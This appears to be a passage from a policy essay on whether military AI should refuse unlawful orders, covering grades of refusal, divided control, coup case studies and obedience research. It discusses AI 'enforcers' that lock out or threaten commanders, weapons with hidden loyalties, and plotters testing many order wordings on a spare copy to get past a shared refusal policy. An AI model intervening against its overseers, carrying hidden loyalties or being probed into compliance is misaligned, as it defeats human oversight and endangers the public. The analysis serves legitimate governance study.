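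Musandu (2014), in *Humanitarian Algorithms*, described the governor as a "bottleneck" on lethal impulses the robot has already generated. Engineers can inspect a separate filter more easily than a disposition spread through a neural network. But the filter checks only lethal acts, and only against the prohibitions someone has written into it, so it would not stop a robot from detaining members of parliament.

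In *The Duty to Take Precautions in Hostilities, and the Disobeying of Orders* (2021), the lawyers Francis Grimal and Michael Pollard ask whether robots should refuse orders that are manifestly unlawful, that breach the laws of war or the rules of engagement in less obvious ways, or that merely seem immoral. They build on the duty to take precautions. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) lists this duty among three requirements for every attack, which must distinguish military targets from civilians, be proportionate and follow feasible precautions. Proportionality forbids attacks whose expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. The duty of precautions includes calling off an attack when it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one.

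The duty to stop an attack that becomes unlawful gives refusal a role even when commanders act in good faith. An officer may lawfully order a strike on a barracks, and a minute later the drone's camera may show children in the yard. If the drone declines to fire, it does what the officer would have had to do with the same view, and it prevents a lawful order from being carried out unlawfully.

Grimal and Pollard compare such a machine to an aircraft's anti-stall mechanism, which corrects a pilot's error and which people generally welcome. But in 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, killing 346 people, after flight-control software that relied on a single faulty sensor repeatedly pushed the nose down. A drone that wrongly holds fire is usually less dangerous than a plane forced into a dive, but any machine that overrules people still depends on accurate information.

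*Programmed to Obey* (2025) suggests that autonomous weapons could be incompatible with the humanitarian ethos behind the laws of war even if they followed those laws strictly. A soldier can spare an enemy whom the law permits them to kill, such as a frightened conscript washing in a river, but a machine that refuses only unlawful orders would carry out an order to shoot.

### Grades of refusal

Refusal can range from a warning to an armed intervention. The strength of the arguments above depends on the degree of refusal, and the order to fire on the crowd at the cordon shows how these degrees differ.

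| Grade | What the unit does | What the commander can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Tells the commander that the order looks unlawful, then fires if told to go ahead | Everything, after a few seconds |
| Pausing | Holds fire until a human answers | Confirm the order, if communications work |
| Declining | Does not fire, gives its reason, and still accepts recall or shutdown | Withdraw the order, replace or retrain the unit, or send soldiers |
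| Reporting | Tells an authority other than the commander about the order, whether or not it fires | Give the order, knowing that others will hear of it |
| Intervening | Acts against the commander, for instance by locking them out or threatening force | Very little |

A mistaken warning does almost no harm, and warnings could prevent many unlawful acts caused by haste or bad information, such as a strike on a building that the commander does not know is a school. But a warning would not stop a commander who already knows that the order is illegal.

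Pausing has the same weakness if the unit sends its question to the person who gave the order. It is a real check only when someone else must answer, which means sharing control of the force. The unit also needs a rule for what to do if no one replies. *Law at the Speed of AI* notes that a military system may have to act without communications, and faster than a commander can intervene. A unit at the cordon can usually keep holding its fire if it gets no reply, but a ship's missile defence cannot wait for one.

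Declining an order is the mildest response that obstructs a determined commander, and it is the one that Davidson et al. and O’Keefe et al. mainly have in mind. Mistakes become serious at this level, because a false refusal (the refusal of a lawful order) takes away force that the commander was entitled to use.

Reporting can accompany any of the others. Its value depends on who receives the report. If a lieutenant gives the illegal order, a message to headquarters may be enough. If the president gives it, headquarters may be involved, and the message would have to reach a court or the legislature.

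Intervening is the only grade that could stop a coup by other forces, but a system that intervened because of a mistaken judgment would be committing mutiny. Intervening also conflicts with the principle that a system should always accept an order to stop.

In *Military AI*, Probasco and Jang (2025) imagine a drone above My Lai, the Vietnamese village where American troops massacred civilians in 1968. They call it a "Thompson drone", after Hugh Thompson, a helicopter pilot who tried to stop the killing. The drone recognises that the people below are unarmed and tells the troops so, by text message or in a synthetic voice. Probasco and Jang wrote that such a drone was not yet possible but increasingly plausible.

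They sort military AI into three roles by how much discretion the machine has over goals and how free the humans are to ignore it. A tool has little discretion. An alarm clock that rings at seven is a tool, even though it interferes with sleep. A clock that advised its owner to find a job with a later start would be a coach, because it would be weighing one goal against another. The Thompson drone is a coach when it urges the troops to put the villagers' safety ahead of the attack and they can ignore it. If it reports the commander to headquarters, the troops are less free to ignore it, just as players are less free to ignore a coach who can send them off the field. If it threatens to shoot them, it becomes an enforcer.

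Warning is clearly coaching, and intervening is enforcement. Declining can work as either, depending on whether the commander has other forces to use. If a drone declines to help soldiers who have rifles, they can carry on without it, so its refusal is still coaching. When machines are the only force available, the commander cannot get round their refusal, and it works like enforcement even though no machine has threatened anyone. Refusal therefore becomes a stronger check as an army automates and the check from human soldiers weakens.

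Probasco and Jang do not recommend enforcers. They doubt that a coach would be enough to prevent another My Lai, since a commander could ignore the drone or shoot it down, but they also say it is unclear whether enforcement would reduce civilian harm. They add that Russian and Chinese leaders may turn to technical systems to avoid relying on junior soldiers they do not trust. This is a serious danger because an enforcer does not have to enforce the law. A drone that can threaten soldiers who are killing villagers can also threaten soldiers who refuse to kill them. A leader planning a coup could use such drones to coerce reluctant troops instead of replacing them.

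### Anthropic's constitution

At least one leading developer, Anthropic, has written this kind of refusal into its model specification. In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, Anthropic observes that people who seize power illegitimately have traditionally needed "many hands", and asks Claude to think of itself as one of those hands. Just as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters, Claude should refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks it to.

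Anthropic absolutely prohibits Claude from helping anyone seize extreme and illegitimate control over society, the military or the economy. In less extreme cases, Claude has to judge whether a use of power is legitimate. It should consider whether the process is fair, whether courts, elections or a free press can hold the power to account, and whether those involved are acting openly. Anthropic's examples of illegitimate conduct include staging coups, indefinitely postponing required elections and defying court rulings.

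This test is broader than the one for law-following AI. If a captured legislature made it legal to cancel an election, a system that only followed the law might help, while Claude would have grounds to refuse. But legitimacy is a vaguer standard than legality, and a company chose it, so the complaint about unelected engineers is stronger here.

Anthropic pairs this refusal with limits on how Claude may resist. Claude may warn, object, pause and decline to take part, but not intervene. It should not deceive the people who legitimately oversee it, sabotage their work, copy itself elsewhere or resist shutdown and retraining. The absolute prohibitions also restrict only Claude's own actions, so it must not help with a coup but has no matching duty to stop one. For now, Anthropic wants Claude to rule out reporting human misconduct to outsiders without authorisation, because it does not think Claude's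 judgment is good enough yet. Claude may report only through channels that its overseers have approved.

None of this necessarily applies to a military model, because the constitution covers only Anthropic's mainline, general-access models. Anthropic acknowledges in it that some models trained for specialised uses do not fully fit the document, but does not list them. In June 2025 the company announced Claude Gov, models for US national security customers, and said that they refuse less often when working with classified material. This is no evidence that Claude Gov would help with a coup, since reading a secret file is very different from obeying an unlawful order. But models reserved for government customers are not general-access models, so readers cannot rely on the constitution to predict how they would respond. A model trained to steer weapons would differ even more from those the constitution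 describes.

### Whether a blocked commander has obeyed the law

In *Autonomous Refusal in Lethal Weapons*, a 2026 essay for the Center for War Studies at the University of Southern Denmark, Arthur Holland Michel argues against the assumption, held by most advocates of refusal, that a machine which blocks violations makes its users more lawful. The assumption is common even among opponents of autonomous weapons. Amnesty International objects to them partly because they cannot refuse an illegal order, which implies that they would be less objectionable if they could.

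Holland Michel answers that preventing someone from breaking the law is different from enabling them to comply with it. A commander complies by intentionally doing what the law requires, which means choosing a lawful strike when they could have ordered an unlawful one. A machine that blocks the unlawful strike breaks the link between the commander's intention and what the law requires. The commander has not broken the law, because the strike never happened, but has not followed it either. Holland Michel calls this result "some third thing". As weapons improve and their refusals match the law more closely, their users have less capacity to comply, and it becomes harder to meet the standards that many people think any lawful use of autonomous weapons must satisfy.

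The objection barely applies to a system that only warns, because the commander still chooses whether to comply and does so with better information. Warning may even strengthen the connection that Holland Michel wants to protect. Pausing delays the choice but returns it to a human, so it does little damage to that connection if the human can respond. Reporting leaves the choice in place and deters bad choices, as the law does when it threatens punishment.

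The objection gains force when a system declines an order. A commander who orders the system to fire on a crowd and is refused has not complied with the law. But the law has long dealt with similar cases. An officer who tries to shoot a prisoner and finds that the rifle has jammed has not complied either, and prosecutors would call it an attempt. US military law also punishes soliciting another person to commit a crime even if nobody goes on to commit it, although it is doubtful that giving an order to a machine would count. So for a commander with criminal intent, the "third thing" between compliance and a completed crime is not entirely new.

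The objection is more troubling when an ordinary, decent commander comes to rely on the machine. Suppose an officer approves 40 strikes in a shift without weighing the likely harm to civilians, trusting the drones to refuse any strike that is excessive. The drones refuse three and carry out 37, all of them lawful, but the officer has not made the judgment that the law of war requires of people who decide on attacks. If the drones fail to recognize an excessive strike on the next shift, no human will have checked it. One remedy is to combine grades, so that the machine asks for the commander's assessment before it shows its own and declines only if the commander insists on something plainly unlawful.

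Intervening does the most damage because it removes the commander's control over far more than the unlawful act. A drone that points its gun at an officer leaves the officer no real choice, whatever the law requires.

The strongest reply to these objections is that potential victims are protected whether the commander reconsiders or the machine declines to fire. Holland Michel concedes that the practical consequences of refusal might be indistinguishable from those of deliberate compliance. A human soldier who refuses to shoot frustrates the commander in the same way, and few people would complain that the soldier has denied the commander a chance to obey the law. But the soldier has complied with the law even if the commander has not, while on Holland Michel's account a machine's refusal may leave nobody who has. O'Keefe and colleagues would address this by giving the machine a legal duty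 of its own, so that something in the chain of command has complied.

A machine that wrongly refuses to intercept a missile takes a lawful choice away from the commander and leaves the people on the ground unprotected. That is a good reason to prefer warnings to refusals in a fast battle against a foreign army. Refusals are better in a coup, because someone who plans to overturn an election will ignore a warning and confirm the order after a pause. The safety of a crowd targeted by that order then depends on the machine refusing it.

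## The case for limits outside the system

Strict obedience and trained refusal both rely mostly on a single design. An obedient force fails when the wrong person holds the credentials, while a gap in refusal training causes the whole force to fail because every unit shares it. People who want limits outside the system would rather not depend on either approach. Some would ban autonomous force or restrict it tightly. Others would allow it but divide control among enough people and organisations that no small group could use it alone.

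### Prohibition

In March 2026, Human Rights Watch urged governments meeting in Geneva to support and strengthen a draft treaty that would ban and regulate autonomous weapons. It argues that these weapons would struggle to tell civilians from combatants or to cope with complex scenes such as protests, partly because they miss subtle clues to a person's intent. It also argues that opaque, unpredictable systems would make it hard to hold operators or developers accountable, and that software biases could disproportionately harm groups such as people of colour and people with disabilities.

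The first of these arguments could weaken with time, since better models might learn to interpret a crowd's behavior. The accountability argument does not depend on accuracy in the same way, because even a very accurate weapon will sometimes kill the wrong person. Prohibition would also make a coup harder, simply because a president who has no autonomous force must persuade soldiers to take part.

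The treaty has made little progress. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. A week before the convention's review conference in November, Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) warned that inaction would leave civilians dangerously exposed. Halfway through the conference, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots published *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. But the 128 parties could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban, according to *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). The convention works by consensus, so a few governments can block what most of the others want.

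Even a successful treaty might not cover a coup. The convention deals with armed conflict, and its amended text excludes riots and similar internal disturbances. The parties could give a new protocol a wider scope, but many governments would be reluctant to let a treaty govern what they do at home. Compliance would also be hard to check, because a software change alone can often make a remotely controlled drone autonomous.

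### Amodei's argument about drone armies

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, accepts that democracies may need autonomous weapons. His January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, describes swarms of millions or billions of armed drones that could defeat any army and also suppress dissent by following every citizen around. His main fear is that too few "fingers on the button" would let a handful of people operate such a force without anyone else's cooperation.

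In CBS News' *Read the full transcript of our interview with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, from late February, Amodei gives the example of an army of 10 million drones coordinated by one person or a small group. If ten people shared control equally, each would command a million drones, which is not far short of the number of active-duty troops in the US military. A general with that many soldiers depends on thousands of officers to pass orders down, and any of them can object. Amodei argues that military accountability relies on human common sense all along this chain, and that the drone army has no such chain.

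Amodei also argued in the interview that the AI systems of the time were "nowhere near reliable enough" for fully autonomous weapons, which might shoot a civilian or their own side. ARI, the advocacy group that published *Hands on the Trigger*, gives a reason to expect such errors. A model trained on overhead images of Houston would do worse on images of Russia or Germany, and might give wrong answers with high confidence. A force trained for a foreign front could make similar errors when facing a crowd in its own capital.

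Models have improved since February, and if they become reliable enough, the objection about reliability will disappear. The worry about too few people will then become more serious, because a reliable drone army is also more useful to someone planning a coup.

Amodei does not categorically oppose autonomous weapons. He told CBS News that the United States might need them because its adversaries may build them, and that Anthropic had offered to help the Pentagon prototype them in a closed test environment. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, his June essay, argues that autonomous weapons, and especially the systems that coordinate them, should have to respond to court orders, legislation and senior human overseers. It suggests that a court or legal review panel could hold an "off switch", that developers could train the systems to seek out and respond to legitimate oversight, or both. It also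 proposes banning fully autonomous weapons from domestic use, including by the police.

Amodei's proposal combines two of the three answers, since the off switch is an external limit and the training creates a disposition. It leaves most of the practical details open, including who would appoint the panel, how quickly it would have to act, and what the machines should do if a president and a court both claim to be the legitimate authority. In February Amodei said the country still needed a conversation about "who is holding the button and who can say no", and the June essay lists candidates without choosing between them.

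### Dividing control

Davidson and colleagues describe in more detail how a military could divide control. Their basic rule is that no one person should command enough autonomous weapons to stage a coup, and they suggest two ways to prevent this. One keeps the existing chain of command and puts junior officers in charge of small groups of weapons, so a general could use a large force only by going through these officers. The other lets a large force act as a single coordinated group, but only on orders that several people have approved. Bigger changes of objective would need more approvals, and a court might be able to veto unlawful orders.

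The first approach in effect caps the force each person commands. A related idea is to limit the number of drones per operator. DroneXL (2026), a trade publication, predicted in March that at least one Western government would propose a non-binding ratio within six months. Requiring more operators adds little protection if they only watch screens and cannot stop the drones or countermand an order.

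Another limit is geographic. Davidson and colleagues would ban the domestic use of military AI, but would tentatively allow it against foreign invaders and hostile AI systems inside the country's borders. That exception would need careful drafting, because leaders who turn troops on protesters often call the protesters foreign agents.

They would also buy autonomous weapons from several suppliers, so that a supplier that had secretly made its weapons loyal to someone else would control only part of the force. The suppliers could not all rely on the same developer's AI to design or pilot their weapons, because that developer could then compromise every one of them.

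Limits that apply only to weapons would miss general-purpose robots that someone could quickly convert into a military force. Davidson and colleagues argue that these robots need similar safeguards because a machine's capabilities matter more than its makers' intentions.

### If the force occupied parliament

Suppose the force of 2,000 units is guarding the capital district after a bombing. On the second night, a president who has just lost an election orders it to occupy parliament and keep the members out until further notice.

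A ban on domestic use would have prevented this, since the units would not have been in the capital. The drawback is that human soldiers or police would have had to guard the district after the bombing.

Under a rule on approvals, the president would need new signatures, because occupying parliament is a different objective from guarding the district. But the president could avoid the word "occupy" and order the force to extend its cordon to parliament's doors to protect its members. Unless someone or something recognises this as a new objective, nobody will ask for the signatures.

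A cap of 100 units per officer would spread the force among 20 officers, but the president wouldn't need all of them. If 300 units could hold the building while the rest stayed where they were, three willing officers would be enough. Ten soldiers once carried out a coup in Ghana. A safe cap therefore depends on the smallest force that could seize the building and on who else might intervene, rather than on the size of the whole force.

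A geofence 200 metres around parliament would not stop units from forming a ring 201 metres away and turning every member back.

Independent suppliers would do little here, because the president would have valid authority over all the units even if two companies had each built half. Splitting production would help if one company's units had a fault or a hidden loyalty. Someone else could then order the other company's thousand units to hold their positions, at some risk of a battle between machines in the middle of the capital.

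A court with an off switch could stop the whole force, but only if the judges learned of the order, could meet at night and had not been detained. Plotters would also have reason to seize the switch first.

Suppose that all these limits work. The president gives up on occupying the building, and the force continues its original mission with valid approval, outside the geofence and under 20 separate officers. A member of parliament then shows a pass at the cordon. A unit may let her through, send her to another checkpoint or hold her for two hours while it verifies her identity. If units across the district delay 60 opposition members in these ways, parliament may lack the numbers to hold a vote, although no unit has fired a shot or crossed a boundary. The outcome depends on how the units treat people inside the area where they are allowed to be.

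### Speed, waivers and collusion

The most common objection is that limits cause delay. ARI, which favours stronger human control, concedes that autonomy is most useful where an enemy has cut communications. It asks Congress for a modest limit, a required window of at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous system uses lethal force. The rule would exempt defensive systems that have no time to wait, and operational commanders could waive it.

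Five seconds may be enough to stop an obvious mistake but is hardly enough to judge an order's legality. The waiver also makes the rule useless against a commander who is part of a coup. Divided control takes less time than a pause before every shot, because the approvals come when the mission begins or its objective changes. The cap is a bigger disadvantage in a fast battle, where 20 officers with 100 drones each will coordinate less well than one program with 2,000. Delay and weaker coordination matter less at home, where a force can usually wait.

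Waivers are a more serious problem. A head of state who commands the armed forces may be able to suspend a limit by signing an order. How hard a limit is to remove depends on where it is set. A defence secretary can rewrite a Pentagon directive, while repealing a statute takes a vote in Congress. Removing a hardware limit takes labour. If each unit took a technician half an hour, ten technicians working around the clock would need 100 hours, or just over four days, to convert all 2,000. If the limit were a software setting, one person might remove it from every unit in minutes.

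Davidson and colleagues accept that a powerful leader could remove many safeguards, but give reasons to think the safeguards would still help. Removing shared authority takes power away from other officials, who may resist. Leaders also have less of an excuse to remove a limit that barely hinders ordinary use. And many leaders who would take an easy opportunity to seize power would never plan for years to create one.

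The delay matters only if someone notices and can act on it. Four days of technicians dismantling safety equipment would be easy to hide from a legislature unless it had inspectors at the base. A patient leader could also remove the limits long before they were needed, perhaps during a border crisis when objecting would look unpatriotic, and then never restore them. A waiver that expired after 30 days would make this harder. ARI adds that limits are much easier to impose before a system enters service, because once it is in use the programme has supporters and units rely on it.

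Officials can also collude. Davidson and colleagues warn that two programmers who review each other's code might conspire to approve a hidden loyalty, and the same concern applies to people who approve missions. Suppose an order needs three approvals from a panel of five, and each member has a 20% chance of going along with a coup. If they decide independently, the chance of getting three approvals is about 6%, compared with 20% if one such person decided alone. But if the president has replaced the panel with loyalists who each have an 80% chance of agreeing, the chance rises to 94%, which makes the panel a weaker safeguard than one independent official.

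So the method of appointment matters more than the number of signatures. For a centralised AI project, Davidson and colleagues suggest that the legislature might have to approve who is appointed to or removed from the top positions. The same rule would make it harder to pack a panel that controls weapons. Members from other branches of government would be even harder to replace, but a hostile legislature could then obstruct a lawful deployment. Requiring three of five approvals instead of all five reduces this danger, since one absent or obstructive member cannot block the order.

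### Combining limits with obedience and refusal

A military can adopt any of these limits without deciding whether its AI should refuse unlawful orders. If the system is strictly obedient, for example, a law could say that an order to a large force counts as properly authenticated only if three officials have signed it. The system would still make no legal judgments, but the president could no longer command the force alone.

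Ordinary code can check whether an order carries three valid signatures, but it is much harder for it to recognise that "extend the cordon to the doors" is a new objective that needs them. A refusal-capable system could compare each new order with the mission the officials approved, and decline to go beyond that mission until they had signed again.

Checking whether an order exceeds the mission is a narrower task than judging whether it is lawful. The system does not have to interpret the constitution or decide who won the election, and testers can write thousands of orders that do or do not exceed a given mission and count its mistakes. A mistaken refusal would usually delay the order until the signatures are collected. If all the officials approve an unlawful order, the approval rule offers no protection, and only a system that also refuses on legal grounds would stop. The rule also depends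 on the system's disposition to notice when an order exceeds its mission, because a unit that treats the president's new wording as routine will proceed without the second and third signatures.

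## What refusal by human soldiers has and has not prevented

The case for machines that refuse unlawful orders depends on people already refusing them often enough to matter. *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, by Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, warns that as AI replaces officials and soldiers, nobody will be left to refuse unlawful orders or deliberately delay them. Its example is South Korea in December 2024. Soldiers did obstruct an unlawful operation, but few of them refused outright, and prosecutors have since charged some of the best-known refusers over orders they did carry out.

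### South Korea, December 2024

President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law at 22:27 on 3 December 2024, during a deadlock with the opposition-controlled National Assembly. Troops and police went to the Assembly, and troops also went to the National Election Commission. A majority of the Assembly's 300 members can demand an end to martial law, so Yoon had to keep at least 150 of them from voting. At 01:02, 190 lawmakers voted to lift it, and the troops soon withdrew. In February 2026, the Seoul Central District Court sentenced Yoon to life imprisonment for leading an insurrection, and he has appealed. Verfassungsblog's *The Price of Constitutional Subversion* (2026) explains that the court saw sending the army to stop the Assembly from functioning as the decisive act.

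The clearest open refusals came from military lawyers. *The Professional Duty to Resist Unlawful Orders* (Won, 2025) describes how Colonel Yoon Bi-na, legal director of the Defense Counterintelligence Command, and all six of her colleagues objected to an order to seize the election commission's servers. Lieutenant Colonel Ryu Ga-young, legal director of the Army's 1st Corps, reported that an order to set up a joint situation room with the police was illegal. Her corps sent no troops, although others did.

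Other officers slowed the operation without openly defying anyone. Helicopters carrying troops needed Colonel Kim Moon-sang's permission to cross Seoul's airspace. He turned them away three times, starting at 22:46, because he was not given a clear purpose for the flights, which someone in his job would ordinarily ask for. The helicopters reached the Assembly about 40 minutes late. At the election commission, soldiers who thought their orders were illegal stalled by eating instant noodles at a convenience store, as The Korea Times (2024) reported, and nobody took the servers.

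Soldiers also held back from violence. The Diplomat's *The Martial Law Crisis* (2025) reports that the commander of the 1st Airborne Brigade kept the live ammunition himself and told his troops to avoid contact with civilians. No soldier fired at the crowd, but apparently none was ordered to, so this was restraint rather than a refusal to fire.

Vague orders contributed to the delay. A retired general told The Diplomat that field commanders received only broad directives such as "occupy the National Assembly", with no rules of engagement. Many of these officers used their broad authorization to do as little as possible. A machine inclined to satisfy its commander's unstated wishes might instead do as much as it could.

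Colonel Cho Sung-hyun, the most famous of the refusers, obeyed some orders and resisted others. Hankyoreh 21's *조성현 대령의 그날, ‘공’과 ‘과’ 무엇이 앞서는가* (2026) reconstructs his night from testimony. He had already sent troops to the Assembly when, at about 00:42, his commander told him to enter the main building and drag the lawmakers out. Yoon had just telephoned that commander three times, suggesting four soldiers could carry out each lawmaker. Cho said he understood, then called back about a minute later to ask his commander to reconsider. He later told prosecutors that he did not know the law but clearly felt he should not do it. He says he never passed the order on to the 15 men who had climbed into the Assembly grounds, but he did pass on a revised order to clear a path for special forces bringing lawmakers out.

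Cho became known for telling reinforcements not to cross Seogang Bridge, which leads to the Assembly. The 50 soldiers reached the bridge at about 01:04, two minutes after the vote, and their officer testified that Cho told them to wait at about 01:20. That order may have prevented a clash, but it came too late to protect the vote. His decision not to pass on the earlier order, 20 minutes before the vote, could have mattered much more.

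Cho received a medal in September 2025. One special counsel had declined to charge him, partly because he had quickly undone the unlawful situation he helped to create. A second special counsel indicted him in August 2026. The prosecution says Cho sent troops into the grounds even after the vote and told the reinforcements to go in and drag people out (최, 2026, *홍장원·조성현도 내란 가담"…종합특검, 58명 기소*).

Others credited with refusing Yoon's orders have also since been convicted or indicted. Won praises the national police chief for not arresting lawmakers, but he sent police to the Assembly and received a 12-year sentence. Newsday reports that the Constitutional Court found he carried out Yoon's orders while clearly aware that they were unlawful. Won also praises Hong Jang-won, a deputy head of the intelligence service, for ignoring a direct order from Yoon. Prosecutors have now indicted Hong, alleging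 that he told his staff to set up contacts with the police and the counterintelligence command. A week after the crisis, SOFX's *South Korean Special Forces Commander Refused Orders from President* (2024) credited Lieutenant General Kwak Jong-keun with refusing. In September 2026 a court sentenced him to nine years in prison and four other commanders to between 10 and 18, according to The Korea Times' *Ex-military commanders get severe prison terms for martial law roles* (2026).

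Assembly staff and citizens also slowed the operation. *2 years later, Assembly security officer recounts holding off martial law troops* (Park, 2026) reports an interview with a guard who held on to two soldiers as they pushed past Assembly staff. Citizens blocked troops with their bare hands. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon in April 2025, it attributed the Assembly's quick vote to the citizens' resistance and to the passive way soldiers and police had carried out their duties.

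It is hard to know how much each delay contributed to Yoon's failure. Asia News Network's opinion article *Who do the soldiers stand for?* argues that he would probably have succeeded if the helicopters had arrived 40 minutes earlier, Cho's soldiers had crossed the bridge, and special forces had quickly dragged the lawmakers out. The halt at the bridge came too late to affect the vote. The effect of the helicopter delay is less clear. The helicopters arrived almost an hour before Yoon's calls about carrying lawmakers out, so troops who came earlier might just have waited longer for a clear order, but they might also have sealed the building while it was still nearly empty. The argument is strongest about dragging the lawmakers out, because soldiers were already inside the grounds and did not do what Yoon wanted in time.

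### My Lai, 1968, and Beijing, 1989

On 16 March 1968, American soldiers killed between 175 and 500 people, mostly old men, women and children, in the Vietnamese village of My Lai. A few soldiers refused to take part. Robert Maples, a machine-gunner, testified at Lieutenant William Calley's court martial that he had refused Calley's order to fire on villagers in a ditch. Calley and others shot them anyway.

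Hugh Thompson, the helicopter pilot who inspired the hypothetical drone described earlier, did much more than refuse. He landed several times to help villagers and, as Probasco and Jang recount, argued face to face with a lieutenant who told him to mind his own business. He then went to get civilians out of a bunker, telling his crew to shoot if the American soldiers opened fire. Helicopters flew about ten people to safety. Thompson also reported the killing to his superiors, and the commander of the operation then told the troops to stop.

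By then most of the victims were dead. The Army tried to cover up the massacre, which became public only in late 1969, after a former soldier wrote to members of Congress and other officials. Calley was the only person convicted. Thompson could do more than Maples because he had his own aircraft, weapons and radio, and was in a different chain of command.

A far more senior officer's refusal achieved less in Beijing in 1989. On 18 May, Major General Xu Qinxian, commander of the elite 38th Group Army, received an order to send 15,000 troops and 200 to 300 armoured vehicles into the city to enforce martial law against pro-democracy protesters. According to his account in the trial record in Human Rights in China's *The Case of Xu Qinxian Resisting the Martial Law Order* (2025), he argued for a political solution and suggested that the country's highest party and state bodies discuss the matter.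 He thought the unit should carry out the order but was personally unwilling to take part.

Xu still telephoned the order to his army. Torigian (2026), in *Obedience, Ambiguity, and Punishment*, writes that fellow officers, who did not know that the leadership had already decided to remove him, persuaded him the next day to lead the troops after all. The army went in without him. Crowds blocked it on 20 May, but on 3 and 4 June soldiers killed hundreds of unarmed people, or by some estimates thousands, according to The New York Times' *The Secret Trial of the General Who Refused to Attack Tiananmen Square*. Xu was sentenced to five years in prison.

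His lawyer called his conduct "passive non-execution" and stressed that he had not obstructed the troops. That helped his defence, but it also explains why his refusal had so little effect. Anyone of suitable rank could replace him, and the order had already reached others.

The two cities also differed in what people could do with a delay. In Seoul, a few hours were enough for lawmakers to meet and use a constitutional power. In Beijing, crowds held the army off for two weeks. Torigian notes that many in the party hoped an emergency session of the legislature would find a peaceful way out, but no session met before the troops returned.

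These cases are famous because somebody refused, so they say little about how often soldiers refuse or how often refusal works.

### How readily people obey

The best-known evidence on obedience comes from psychologist Stanley Milgram's *Behavioral Study of Obedience* (1963). Milgram told 40 men to give another person increasingly strong electric shocks for wrong answers in a memory test. The shocks were fake, but the switches went up to 450 volts. When a man hesitated, an experimenter told him to continue. Twenty-six of the 40 men (65%) continued to 450 volts.

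Jerry Burger repeated part of the experiment in *Replicating Milgram* (2009). To protect the participants, he stopped it at 150 volts, when the supposed victim first demanded to be let out. Twenty-eight of 40 people were ready to continue, compared with 33 of 40 in Milgram's version of the same set-up.

Milgram's other versions of the experiment are more useful for thinking about soldiers:

- When two other apparent participants, really actors, refused to go on, only 4 of 40 people gave the maximum shock.
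- When two experimenters gave contradictory instructions, none of the 20 participants reached it.
- When someone else pressed the switch and the participant did a supporting task, 37 of 40 stayed to the end.

In *Meta-Milgram* (2014), Haslam, Loughnan and Perry combined 21 of Milgram's conditions, covering 740 people, and found that 43.6% of them gave the maximum shock. Obedience was common, but it depended heavily on the situation.

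The comparison with soldiers is loose. Milgram's participants could have walked out without punishment, and some later said they had doubted the shocks were real. A soldier who refuses may go to prison, which should make refusal rarer, although soldiers are also trained in the law and know the danger is real. Still, the third result above is worrying for automated forces. The people who remain would mostly do supporting tasks such as charging batteries, updating software and relaying orders, while machines carried out the violence.

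### Coups as coordination problems

The effect of the two rebellious actors resembles what the political scientist Naunihal Singh found in real coups. His book *Seizing Power* (2014) draws on a detailed study of ten coup attempts in Ghana and on data from around the world. It argues that most officers care more about avoiding a fight within the army than about backing the side they prefer, so they try to join whichever side they expect the others to join. Plotters often seize a radio station and announce that they have already won, because the coup will succeed if enough officers believe them.

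This helps explain why the effect of a single refusal varies so much. If an officer's refusal convinces others that the plot is failing, they have a reason to hold back too, but they will probably go along if they never hear of the refusal or see the officer immediately replaced. China's leaders seem to have understood this. Torigian suggests they wanted to make an example of Xu and ensure he could not waver again at a more critical moment.

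In Seoul, Cho first objected that his unit could not do the job alone, and he urged his commander to talk to the head of the special forces. Twenty minutes later, the Assembly's vote gave every soldier in the city the same public signal that martial law was collapsing. Even the commanders who later went to prison withdrew their troops after the vote. It is hard to tell whether they did so because the vote was legally binding or because it showed them which side was winning.

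The theory also implies that soldiers who would rather not take part in a coup may still join because each expects the others to. Even if almost all soldiers privately dislike unlawful orders, there is no guarantee that any will refuse.

### One hundred soldiers or one hundred copies

If a plot needs all 100 soldiers in a unit, and each independently has a 10% chance of refusing, the chance that they all comply is 0.9^100, or about 0.003%. If the soldiers are replaced with 100 machines that share one AI policy, and that policy has a 10% chance of refusing the order, the machines will either all refuse or all comply, so the chance that they all comply is 90%. On these assumptions, automation makes the plot likely to succeed when it would otherwise almost certainly fail.

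But a plot rarely needs every soldier. If 60 of the 100 are enough, it fails only when at least 41 refuse. At a 10% refusal rate, an average of ten would refuse, so the plotters would almost always get their 60. The identical machines would still stop them one time in ten, which makes the machines the better safeguard here. The table shows the chance that the plotters get the force they need at different rates of refusal.

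| Chance of refusal | Independent soldiers, all 100 needed | Independent soldiers, 60 needed | Identical machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.003% | Almost 100% | 90% |
| 30% | Almost 0% | 99% | 70% |
| 50% | Almost 0% | 3% | 50% |

If a plot needs 60 soldiers and each decides independently whether to refuse, refusal does almost nothing to stop it until the refusal rate approaches 40%, above which it quickly becomes very effective. Whether human soldiers are a good safeguard therefore depends mainly on how many of them the plot needs.

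Singh's work suggests that soldiers do not decide independently. Suppose that on nine nights out of ten they expect the plot to succeed, and each has a 5% chance of refusing. On the tenth night, word spreads that the plot is failing, and the chance rises to 55%. The average is still 10%, but a plot that needs 60 soldiers now fails about one night in ten, as it would with identical machines. However, people outside the plot can influence what soldiers believe that night, for example by holding a vote on live television. Identical machines would respond to such news only if their shared policy took it into account.

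A good shared policy could also do better than a group of soldiers. Suppose the plot needs only ten of the 100, and the chance of refusal is 90%. The plotters would find ten willing soldiers about 55% of the time if each soldier decided independently, but would succeed only 10% of the time with identical machines. This matters for coups by very small groups, like those in Ghana and Dahomey.

This comparison is too favourable to the machines in one respect, because plotters can practise on them. Suppose each wording of an unlawful order has an independent 10% chance of getting past the shared policy. Someone who privately tried 20 wordings on a spare copy would have an 88% chance of finding at least one that worked, and could then send it to every unit. A general who tried 20 versions of an illegal order on 20 colonels would take a much bigger risk, since any of them might reveal the plot.

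### What an AI substitute would have to reproduce

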